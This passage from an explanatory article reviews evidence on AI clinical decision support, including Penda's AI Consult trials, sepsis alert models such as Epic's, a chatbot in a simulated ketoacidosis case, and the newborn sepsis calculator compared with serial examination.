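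Malnutrition is a useful test of the prompts because clinicians detect it partly by measuring a child's upper arm. The instructions published with the first study specify this measurement for children between six months and five years old, and a red alert if a low result doesn't lead to a diagnosis of malnutrition. In the trial, officers diagnosed malnutrition in 49 of 130 eligible children (38%) with AI and 43 of 120 (36%) without it. The samples are small, but they show no sign of a large benefit, even though the prompt was unusually specific.

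Korom and colleagues don't report separate error reductions for children, though treatment errors were more common in younger patients. Their safety reports describe an infant who died after a visit with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The visit was in the first month, when alerts weren't reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In another case, a clinician wrongly diagnosed a peptic ulcer in a child, and AI Consult offered no better alternative.

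### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda used a "left in red" rate to measure how often clinicians left a problem unresolved. This was the share of visits in which the last alert for at least one field was red. The software also generated alerts for a comparison group of clinicians who could not see them. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference.

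Penda then made the software faster and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how to use the tool, and managers contacted clinicians who weren't acting on alerts. Penda showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that an alert about a medicine would appear before the patient collected it. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

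The first month is the best guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches on an AI consultation system. Errors in history and examination fell by 17%, but the reductions in diagnostic errors (6%) and treatment errors (4%) could have been due to chance. These reductions reached 16% and 13% only in the main period. The larger reductions can't be attributed to coaching alone, because the software also improved and no group used the improved version without coaching.

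The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in 28% of cases. This looks like under-reliance, whereas doctors in the trials with planted errors accepted bad advice. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as how well a child looked.

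A clinic that installs a similar tool should therefore expect to spend time on coaching but be careful about making the left-in-red rate a target. An officer can clear an alert about neck stiffness by examining the child's neck, or by typing that the neck is soft without touching it. Comparing clinicians with their colleagues makes it more tempting to skip the examination. Neither study reports that anyone did this, but they could not have detected it from the notes. A clinic could check by having a second clinician examine a sample of the children before they go home.

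## Alerts and AI guidance in emergencies

The Nairobi trial excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation, for whom an AI output is hardest to check. Consultative use takes time that an emergency may not allow, which is why the FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions.

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, killed an estimated 1,877 of the 18,231 children who had it in US hospitals in 2022, according to epocrates' *Sepsis tied to nearly 1 in 5 pediatric hospital deaths nationwide*. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) cites estimates that the risk of death rises by 4–7% for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. But treating someone who doesn't have sepsis also does harm. Large volumes of fluid can collect in the lungs of a patient with failing kidneys,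 and every false alarm takes a nurse away from other patients.

### A simulated child with ketoacidosis

Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when a lack of insulin makes the body break down fat and release acids into the blood. Doctors treat it with fluids, insulin and potassium, and adjust all of them as new blood results arrive, and a mistake can kill a child.

In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) had 12 Italian specialists in childhood diabetes each lead a team treating the same simulated case. Throughout, the teams could consult a GPT-4 chatbot with the latest treatment guidelines and a calculation function added. Afterwards the specialists filled in a questionnaire and described the experience in a structured debriefing.

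The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines correctly, but its recommendations were wordy and took little account of the child's situation, so the specialists had to pick out what applied and verify it when they were busiest. They also reported that it adapted poorly to unusual presentations and couldn't take in subtle signs, such as a change in the child's breathing. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated it +1.4 for novelty, −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability.

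Monzani and colleagues argue that a team able to give the software precise, timed and error-free data probably already knows how to manage the illness. They conclude that a human should lead while AI does defined jobs, such as calculating fluid rates, flagging abnormal blood results or running a checklist. They also want hospitals and regulators to require simulation tests before AI is used for these jobs.

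The conclusion is sensible, but one simulation supports only part of it. No team worked without the chatbot, so the extra mental load is what the specialists felt, not a measured difference. The article reports no treatment errors or wrong advice. Its title calls AI "not ready to lead", but the chatbot never led a team. The specialists belonged to the working group on Italy's guidelines for the condition, so they had less to gain from a reminder of those guidelines than almost anyone. A junior doctor alone at night in a small hospital might gain more, but would also find it harder to spot advice that didn't fit the child.

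GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one could probably give shorter and better-judged advice. Hospitals could also send blood results to the model automatically, which would save typing, but somebody would still have to notice the child's breathing.

One of the article's examples reverses the effect of burst red cells in a blood sample. It suggests they might explain a surprisingly low potassium reading, but burst cells release potassium and raise the reading. The more dangerous mistake would be to accept a normal reading from such a sample when the child's potassium is low, because insulin lowers it further.

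### Sepsis alerts in adults

The specialists could choose when to consult the chatbot, but sepsis alerts arrive unrequested. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis cases were ones that the model detected and clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

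Epic had published much better figures for its sepsis model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors shouldn't treat an alert as a second opinion if their own prescription helped trigger it.

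Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 adult visits and admissions in four health systems. They ran the old version silently alongside it, and the new version did better at every site. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training in three hospitals around Boston.

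The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the other published figures. Wong and colleagues chose the alert threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| Model and site | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan (2021 study) | 7% | 33% | 12% | 1.9 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 13% | 3.5 |
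| Version 2, Oregon | 6.4% | 60% | 26% | 5 |
| Version 2, Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 60% | 25% | 9 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 60% | 20% | 14 |
| Version 2, Tufts (Boston) | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% | 5 |

An alert from the second version is therefore better evidence of sepsis than crackles were of pneumonia in Nepal, but most flagged patients still don't have sepsis because it is uncommon.

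These figures count each patient once, but nurses see every alert. At the four health systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues counted about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the model's ability to identify patients about to develop sepsis fell almost to chance. They think an early false alert often silenced a later, correct one. If a hospital mutes alerts, a nurse should arguably re-examine the patient while they are muted.

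Without a blood count, the second version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour of a visit. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and before a blood count was available, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. If the model catches 60% of the rest, an alert precedes only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

### Between one examination and the next

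The best argument for alerts is that nobody can examine every patient every 15 minutes. A patient who looked well at the evening round may be seriously ill by midnight, and software that checks the record all night may detect the change before staff do. When the second Epic model correctly predicted sepsis, its alert typically came hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis), with a typical lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site.

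A few hours' warning helps only if somebody acts on it. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of another system, TREWS. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians probably confirm the most obvious cases fastest and would have treated many of them quickly without the alert.

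*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The alerts themselves may not have caused the reduction, because hospitals that install them often train staff and change procedures too. That may not matter much to a hospital deciding whether to adopt alerts, training and new procedures together. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second Epic model saves lives.

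### Alerts in children's emergency departments

Doctors disagree somewhat about how visible sepsis is in children. *Predicting pediatric sepsis* (Joseph and Kaplan, 2025) says that clinicians can often recognise it readily at the bedside. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) points out that children who later develop organ failure frequently arrive looking stable, sometimes well enough to go home. Both can be true, since a child may look fairly well at first and plainly ill a few hours later. An alert is most useful in those hours, before the signs are obvious.

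*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a system in live use at two children's emergency departments. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the child. The study compared 741 sepsis cases from before the system was introduced with 1,114 from afterwards.

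Children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%, so the later group may have included milder cases. The model predicted sepsis less accurately than its vendor had reported.

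These results are encouraging for the speed of care, but they come from a retrospective before-and-after comparison. They also can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the huddle. If the benefit came from several clinicians stopping to look at the child, the alert helped by prompting an examination.

A much larger project has so far worked only with past records. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) used 1.6 million emergency visits to develop models and about 719,000 later visits to test them. The models use data from the first four hours of care to predict which children will have sepsis within 48 hours. They exclude infants under two months old. The better type of model had likelihood ratios between 4.7 and 6.2.

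In Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children, enable preemptive care* (2025), the paediatrician Elizabeth Alpern, who worked on the study, says the models find children at risk "without overidentifying those who are not at risk". That seems optimistic. If 0.34% of children develop sepsis, as in the two emergency departments with the live alert, a likelihood ratio of 6.2 raises a flagged child's chance to about 2%, so about 49 of every 50 flagged children would not develop it. A 2% chance of sepsis is a good reason to examine a child again, but not to start aggressive treatment, which Alpern also wants to avoid.

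The models' predictors include the triage urgency score, which staff assign after assessing the child, so a later alert partly repeats that assessment. According to PECARN, the research network that supplied the data, one of the questions to settle before hospitals use the models is what clinicians should do after an alert.

### Nurses who disputed an alert

Some hospitals respond to AI alerts with a fixed protocol. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard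 the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. The mistake was to treat her based on a risk score alone, before anyone had checked for a reason not to.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed an alert that she thought was wrong because she believed the software had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. She understood the rules to require a blood test unless a physician approved an override, and thought she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test was negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, includes the hospital's reply that its protocols are recommended,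 not required, and that nurses who strongly disagree should use their judgement and contact the physician. Either the rules were stricter in practice or the hospital had not made them clear to an experienced nurse.

The test carried a small risk of infection and some cost, so following the alert risked much less here than it would have for Hart. Most tests for a dangerous illness come back negative if doctors order them early enough, so a negative result doesn't prove that testing was a mistake.

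A union survey suggests such conflicts are fairly common. National Nurses United asked 1,042 nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Among those nurses, 17% said they could override the AI, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI, and nurses who had bad experiences with AI may have been more likely to answer, so 24% is probably too high for nurses in general.

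Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. The hospital requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Alerts that are right half the time are very good by the standards of the sepsis models. The problem seems to be that the hospital hasn't provided enough nurses to answer them. Kaiser says it tests and monitors the tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

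Reporting rules, as well as software, can make protocols rigid. US hospitals report how often they complete a set of sepsis treatments within strict time limits, and missing one item can make the whole case count as a failure. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, warn that this can encourage unnecessary antibiotics and fixed volumes of fluid for patients who may not tolerate them. They also cite a large study in which patients whose care met the standard were less likely to die, so hospitals have reason to act quickly. An alert can make inappropriate treatment more common by starting the protocol for many more patients.

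### When the alert and the bedside disagree

An alert should send someone to the patient promptly. Wong and colleagues suggest team huddles or bedside screening by nurses to sort true alerts from false ones. According to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, the intensive care unit at C.S. Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan uses a deliberately oversensitive first alert that leads to a second screen and then a bedside huddle.

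There is usually time to examine the patient after an alert. *The evolution of sepsis care* summarises the 2026 international guidelines, which recommend antibiotics within one hour when sepsis is highly probable, within three hours when it is possible, and more caution when it is unlikely. At the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. An alert alone therefore rarely justifies giving antibiotics within one hour, but it may well do so if the patient is also confused, with cold hands and falling blood pressure.

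A nurse who disagrees with an alert could first repeat the measurements behind it, since a loose sensor can produce an alarming number. The nurse should then tell the doctor which finding contradicts the alert. If the doctor agrees not to treat, the record should give the reason and a time for the next examination. Staff can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a blood test than for a treatment that might hurt the patient. When staff disagree with one treatment, the patient may still need another, as Hart's patient did for her blood pressure.

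Sometimes a patient looks ill but no alert appears. The absence of an alert from the second Epic model only roughly halves the odds of sepsis, so it shouldn't outweigh a worrying examination. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene without waiting for measurable changes.

The software may not measure the relevant sign. UC Davis tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a ward where patients were at risk of bleeding in the brain. Beebe told Scientific American that the sensor tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in this kind of stroke, but that it did not track slurred speech or difficulty waking. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

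### Trust, and the skill to disagree

Clinicians trust AI less as patients get sicker. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory in early 2025. About 75% said they would trust AI for a stable patient, 47% for a deteriorating one, and 44% for a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The patients were hypothetical, and most of the clinicians had never used AI at work.

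Of the 11 clinicians interviewed, 10 preferred alerts they could choose to review over automatic ones. However, Penda's clinicians often went without advice when they had to request it. In an emergency, the clinician who most needs a warning may be too busy to ask for it.

The intensive-care physician who wanted AI to be an extension of the physical examination also worried about losing the skill of examining. They described their own skills as "not on par with my predecessors" and thought those of younger colleagues had eroded further. This is one person's impression, and the decline they described began before clinicians had much AI to rely on. Jeff Breslin, who has worked at a Michigan trauma centre since 1995 and trains nurses there, has noticed something closer to automation bias. He told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations,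 according to Becker's Hospital Review.

If they are right, the alerts could also get worse. Epic's second version relies partly on nurses' recorded assessments, and another warning system, CONCERN, relies on nurses almost entirely. It identifies patients whom nurses are checking more often or describing in notes with phrases such as "seems off". Early results suggested that it could warn of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods, but it can do so only if nurses keep checking on patients who worry them without waiting for an alert.

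## Newborn sepsis: risk calculator and repeated examination

Doctors can decide which newborns may have sepsis either by calculating a risk score or by examining the baby repeatedly. Researchers have studied both methods, so newborn sepsis offers an unusually direct comparison between a calculated risk and an examination.

Early-onset sepsis is a bacterial infection of the blood, or of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, in the first 72 hours after birth. The bacteria usually reach the baby from the mother's gut or birth canal during labour. The infection affects about 1 in 2,000 babies born at term, according to *Management of Neonates Born at ≥35 0/7 Weeks’ Gestation*, a 2018 American Academy of Pediatrics clinical report by Puopolo, Benitz and Zaoutis. About 60% of infected term babies need intensive care, and 2–3% of infected babies born at 35 weeks or later die.

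### Hundreds treated for each infection

Sepsis is hard to recognise at first. A newborn who breathes fast may have it or may just be adjusting to life outside the womb, and some infected babies look well for hours. The standard test is a blood culture, in which a laboratory checks whether bacteria grow. A positive result takes a median of 21 hours, according to *Evaluation and Management of Sepsis in the First Week After Birth* (2026), a guideline from the University of North Carolina's Newborn Critical Care Center. Doctors can't safely wait that long with a sick baby, so they start antibiotics and stop them if nothing grows.

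For years, US guidelines led doctors to do this for many healthy babies too. Kuzniewicz, Puopolo and colleagues (2017), in *A Quantitative, Risk-Based Approach to the Management of Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis*, explain that the guidelines relied on data from a time when sepsis was 5 to 10 times as common. Hospitals have since made sepsis much rarer by giving antibiotics in labour to women who carry group B streptococcus, a bacterium usually harmless to the mother. The guidelines also called for antibiotics for every baby whose mother had a suspected infection of the womb, and doctors often suspected one from a temperature of 38°C alone.

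Puopolo and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors would have to treat about 450 of these babies for each confirmed infection. *Stratification of Risk of Early-Onset Sepsis in Newborns ≥34 Weeks’ Gestation* (Escobar, Puopolo and colleagues, 2014) describes a hospital that gave antibiotics to about 770 of 7,004 newborns (11%), though only about 3 (0.04%) had a confirmed infection.

Treatment often separates the baby from the mother, which can delay breastfeeding. Studies have also linked antibiotics in infancy with later asthma, food allergy and obesity, but haven't shown that the antibiotics cause them.

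### A formula that includes the examination

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system with its own hospitals, developed a sepsis risk calculator so that doctors could treat fewer healthy babies. The calculator is a regression with a few fixed coefficients, not modern machine learning, but with both, the question is how far a number may replace examining the patient. The calculator is much easier to analyze, because Kaiser Permanente's *FAQ for EMR Implementation* (2021) gives the whole equation for the original version.

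The developers used records of 608,014 births between 1993 and 2007, and compared all 350 babies who had sepsis with 1,063 who didn't. The calculator first estimates the risk of sepsis at birth from the length of the pregnancy, the mother's highest temperature before delivery, how long before the birth her waters broke, whether she carries group B streptococcus, and any antibiotics she had in labour. It then multiplies the odds of sepsis by a likelihood ratio for the baby's condition.

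The table shows how strongly each item changes the odds, calculated from Kaiser's coefficients and ratios.

| Item | Odds of sepsis multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Mother's highest temperature, for each extra 1°F (0.6°C) | 2.4 |
| Birth at 35 weeks rather than 40 | 5.9 |
| Waters broken for 18 hours rather than 6 | 1.5 |
| Mother carries group B streptococcus | 1.8 |
| Broad-spectrum antibiotics at least 4 hours before birth | 0.31 |
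| Baby equivocal rather than well-appearing | 12 |
| Baby ill rather than well-appearing | 52 |

Whether a baby is well or ill changes the odds of sepsis as much as a difference of about 4.5°F (2.5°C) in the mother's temperature would.

Suppose a baby is born at 40 weeks, six hours after the waters broke. The mother doesn't carry group B streptococcus and had no antibiotics, and her temperature reached 100.3°F (37.9°C). If the hospital's background rate is set at 0.6 per 1,000, the equation also gives this baby a risk at birth of 0.6 per 1,000. The odds are 0.0006 ÷ 0.9994, or about 0.0006. If the baby looks well, the odds become 0.0006 × 0.41, a risk of 0.25 per 1,000.

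| Baby's condition | Ratio in the original calculator | Risk per 1,000 | Best estimate of the ratio | Risk per 1,000 using the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-appearing | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Equivocal | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 2.2 |
| Ill | 21.2 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 8.6 |

Kaiser recommends a blood culture when the risk reaches 1 per 1,000, and antibiotics as well when it reaches 3. The same baby could therefore need neither, be right at the threshold for antibiotics, or clearly qualify for them, depending only on the examination. Occasionally, the mother's history puts the risk at birth above about 7.3 per 1,000, and then even a baby who looks well would qualify for antibiotics.

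As a precaution, the developers set the ratios in the original calculator (0.41, 5.0 and 21.2) at the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals that Escobar and colleagues reported. A reassuring examination therefore lowers the estimated risk slightly less than the data suggest, and a worrying one raises it more. For the equivocal baby above, this raises the estimated risk from 2.2 to the treatment threshold.

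The formula needs repeated examinations because a baby's classification depends partly on how long abnormalities last. A baby counts as equivocal if one abnormality lasts more than four hours, or two or more last over two hours. The abnormalities are a heart rate above 160, more than 60 breaths a minute, an abnormal temperature, and laboured breathing that doesn't require oxygen. A baby counts as ill if, for example, it needs continuing help with breathing or drugs to support the circulation, or has had a seizure. Kaiser Permanente's *General FAQ* (2021) tells staff to recalculate if the baby's condition changes in the first 24 hours.

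The North Carolina guideline warns that the calculator's results "are not intended to be a substitute for clinical judgement". The calculator depends on that judgement, because someone has to assess the baby's condition before it can give a final risk. That risk already reflects the examination, so a doctor who lowers a final risk of 0.25 per 1,000 because the baby looks well has counted the examination twice.

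### Errors in the mother's record

The estimate of risk at birth is only as reliable as the mother's record. Kaiser warns that hospitals that routinely give women fever-lowering drugs in labour will get misleadingly low scores. Under the calculator's coefficients, a drug that lowers the highest recorded temperature by 2°F divides the calculated odds by nearly 6 without treating any infection.

Mothers' screening results for group B streptococcus can also mislead. Escobar and colleagues' scheme placed 55 of the 350 babies with sepsis in its lowest-risk group. Of those 55, 20 had group B streptococcus although their mothers had tested negative or had not been tested. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if those mothers had tested positive, 10 of the 55 babies moved into a higher-risk group.

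*Update to the Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Calculator Utilizing a Contemporary Cohort* (2024) re-estimated the calculator's coefficients from births between 2010 and 2020 and replaced its cautious ratios with best estimates. The new version identified 80% of sepsis cases and the old one 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. The new version recommended antibiotics for 3.7% of babies, compared with the old one's 3.5%.

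Based on these figures, a recommendation to treat has a likelihood ratio of about 22, higher than that of any of the sepsis alerts for adults. They aren't directly comparable, because the calculator's recommendation already takes the examination into account. Sepsis is also so rare in newborns that doctors following the new version would still treat about 170 babies for each infection it identified.

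### Three approaches the academy accepts

Puopolo and colleagues describe three reasonable ways to assess babies born at 35 weeks or later. A hospital can test or treat any baby who has a listed risk factor, such as a suspected infection of the womb. It can use the calculator. Or it can rely mainly on each baby's condition, and test or treat those who look ill at birth or become ill over the next 48 hours.

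Risk-factor lists have been used the longest and require the least work from staff, but they don't define clearly when a newborn is ill. The calculator avoids that problem but requires more frequent checks for babies at moderate risk. At Kaiser, staff check vital signs every four hours for 24 hours if a baby's risk at birth is above 1 per 1,000. Postpartum nurses do much of the assessment, because a paediatrician doesn't see every baby straight after birth.

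Relying on the baby's condition usually means serial physical examination, in which staff repeat a structured examination at fixed intervals and record the result. A Swiss guideline, *Management of neonates at risk of early onset sepsis*, recommends checking breathing, heart rate, temperature, circulation and skin colour at least every four hours. The baby can usually stay with the mother, but the schedule is hard to keep if the hospital sends families home early.

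The academy's report lets hospitals choose whether to examine every newborn this way or only those with risk factors. An examination every four hours for 48 hours comes to 12 per baby, or 12,000 for every 1,000 births. In an Italian hospital studied by Pontello, Favero and colleagues (2021) in *Neonatal Early Onset Sepsis*, 23% of babies had a risk factor. Examining only those babies would reduce the number to about 2,800.

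Examining every baby would help find those who develop sepsis despite a low estimated risk and a good first examination. Puopolo and colleagues estimate that this happens in about 1 in 10,000 births, so staff would do roughly 120,000 examinations for each such baby. Some of these examinations would replace checks that nurses already make, and some might reveal other illnesses, but the workload would still be heavy for a maternity ward short of nurses.

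No approach finds every infected baby at birth. The academy's report says that when a baby who looked well at first becomes ill under observation, this is an expected result of relying on the baby's condition, not a failure of care. Parents need to know this in advance.

### The calculator in California

Kuzniewicz and colleagues followed 204,485 births at Kaiser's hospitals in Northern California from 2010 to 2015. After the full calculator came into use, the share of babies who received antibiotics in their first 24 hours fell from 5.0% to 2.6%. Adjusted for trends over time and other changes, the fall was 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.4). The share who had blood cultures fell from 14.5% to 4.9%.

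The researchers also checked for delayed treatment. If doctors were simply treating babies later, antibiotic use between 24 and 72 hours after birth should have risen, but it stayed at about 0.5%. Both before and after the change, about 5 babies per 100,000 returned to hospital with confirmed sepsis within a week of birth.

Twelve babies born in the calculator period had sepsis. Six were ill at birth and received antibiotics immediately. Five looked well, then developed signs in hospital that led to treatment. One never had any signs, but the calculator put the risk at 2.3 per 1,000, so doctors took a blood culture and started antibiotics when it grew bacteria.

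Two of the twelve received antibiotics later than the old guidelines advised. One was the baby who never had signs. The other had a risk of only 0.15 per 1,000 after birth, although the mother had a temperature of 38.0°C and carried group B streptococcus. At about 36 hours the baby began breathing fast, so staff took a culture. The breathing settled and the family went home, but the culture grew *E. coli* and the hospital called the baby back. Further samples from both babies, taken before any antibiotics, were clear. Kuzniewicz and colleagues think the bacteria may have been in the blood only briefly.

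This is reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that twelve cases are too few to rule out a small increase in harm. Kaiser's hospitals also provide good prenatal care and follow-up, which other hospitals may lack. Pontello and colleagues found a similar fall in antibiotic use in Italy, from 3% to 1.4%, though in far fewer births.

Kuzniewicz and colleagues describe their approach as replacing antibiotics with closer observation, more frequent vital signs and education for parents. Using the calculator therefore meant fewer antibiotics and, for some babies, more examinations.

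### Examination alone in Italy and Norway

Repeated examination has produced similar reductions without a score. Puopolo and colleagues describe an Italian centre that managed 7,628 term babies using risk factors, then 7,611 by examining them every four to six hours until they were 48 hours old. Use of antibiotics, blood cultures and other laboratory tests fell significantly. Two babies in the second group developed sepsis, and staff identified both when signs appeared.

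In *Safety of physical examination alone for managing well-appearing neonates ≥35 weeks gestation*, Berardi, Fornaciari and colleagues studied at-risk babies who looked well. The number who received antibiotics fell from 14 of 500 in an earlier period to 3 of 500 when doctors relied on examination, and none developed sepsis after going home. In 42 of 44 babies with sepsis, signs appeared before the laboratory results. Waiting for signs therefore caused little delay in most of these cases, though the other two show that it can cause more.

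In an earlier study, *Serial physical examinations, a simple and reliable tool for managing neonates*, Berardi, Buffagni and colleagues (2016) followed 216 Italian babies with repeated examinations. Only 12 went on to have tests for sepsis, and only 4 received antibiotics. All 216 had normal outcomes, but sepsis is so rare that this is weak evidence of safety.

In Norway, Vatne, Klingenberg and colleagues (2020) introduced serial examination for term babies with suspected sepsis. Antibiotic exposure fell by more than half. Infected babies were treated no later than before, and none died of infection. Oliveira, Lopes and Basilio (2024), in *Early onset sepsis*, report a smaller difference among 1,086 newborns in Brazil. Under clinical observation, 2.0% received antibiotics, compared with 3.2% under a risk-factor approach.

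Most of these studies compare one period with another, and doctors were becoming more careful with antibiotics anyway. The studies also show that a hospital can cut antibiotic use substantially without a calculator, provided someone examines the newborns.

### A randomised trial in ten Dutch hospitals

The best evidence on the calculator comes from van der Weijden, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure*. They randomly assigned ten hospitals to use either the calculator or the Dutch guideline, a list of risk factors and signs. Each hospital enrolled 183 babies who had at least one of these risk factors or signs. In the calculator hospitals, 7.2% of babies started antibiotics within 24 hours of birth, compared with 26.6% in the guideline hospitals.

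The main safety outcome was whether a baby needed breathing support, needed fluid to treat shock, went to intensive care for sepsis or had confirmed sepsis. At least one of these happened to 7.0% of babies in the calculator hospitals and 14.6% in the others. The calculator is unlikely to have caused all of this difference, because nearly all the events were breathing support, which it cannot directly prevent. At the first assessment, 13% of babies in the calculator hospitals and 28% in the guideline hospitals already had trouble breathing. Adjusting for this difference raised the relative risk from 0.48 to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.92).

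The trial shows that the calculator hospitals did no worse on this broad measure. It provides little evidence about missed sepsis, because only five babies had a confirmed infection, two in the calculator hospitals and three in the others. All five received antibiotics directly after birth.

Babies given antibiotics in the calculator hospitals were treated for longer, a median of 5.5 days compared with 2.1. The researchers suggest that doctors found it harder to stop treating babies whom the calculator had marked as high-risk. The calculator helps doctors decide whether to start antibiotics but not when to stop them. Total antibiotic use was still much lower in the calculator hospitals.

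The table lists the studies that give percentages. The rows can't be ranked against each other because some studies included all births and others only babies at risk.

| Study | Approach | Babies counted | Antibiotics in the comparison group | Antibiotics with the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzniewicz and colleagues | Calculator | All births from 35 weeks | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Pontello and colleagues | Calculator | All births from 35 weeks | 3% | 1.4% |
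| van der Weijden and colleagues | Calculator, randomised | Births from 34 weeks with a risk factor | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| Berardi, Fornaciari and colleagues | Examination alone | At-risk babies who looked well | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Clinical observation | Newborns from 34 weeks | 3.2% | 2.0% |

None of these studies directly compared the calculator with serial examination. The Dutch trial comes closest to separating a score from observation, but the hospitals that used the calculator also used observation.

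### Whether staff look less after a low score

One worry about the calculator is that a low score will lead staff to check the baby less often, though to some extent this is intended. The baby in the worked example, with a risk of 0.6 per 1,000, falls below Kaiser's threshold for checking vital signs every four hours and would get only the ward's routine checks.

Many infected babies have low scores at first. EBSCO summarises an analysis of 234 sepsis cases in which the calculator recommended routine care for 44% at the first assessment and 28% at 12 hours. Of the infected babies who first looked well or had a low estimated risk, 77% became ill within 48 hours. A low score still means sepsis is very unlikely, because so many healthy babies have one. In Escobar and colleagues' lowest-risk group, which contained 85% of all births, the sepsis rate was 0.11 per 1,000. But a ward that stopped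 examining babies with low scores would miss a good share of its sepsis cases.

Staff in the Dutch trial did not appear to watch babies less when they used the calculator. They noted a change in condition in 25% of babies in the calculator hospitals and 12% in the others, which the researchers think may reflect the calculator's emphasis on repeated observation. Staff in the calculator hospitals also had more time to notice changes, because the trial required at least 24 hours of observation there, compared with 12 in the others. A hospital that used the calculator without this requirement might get a different result.

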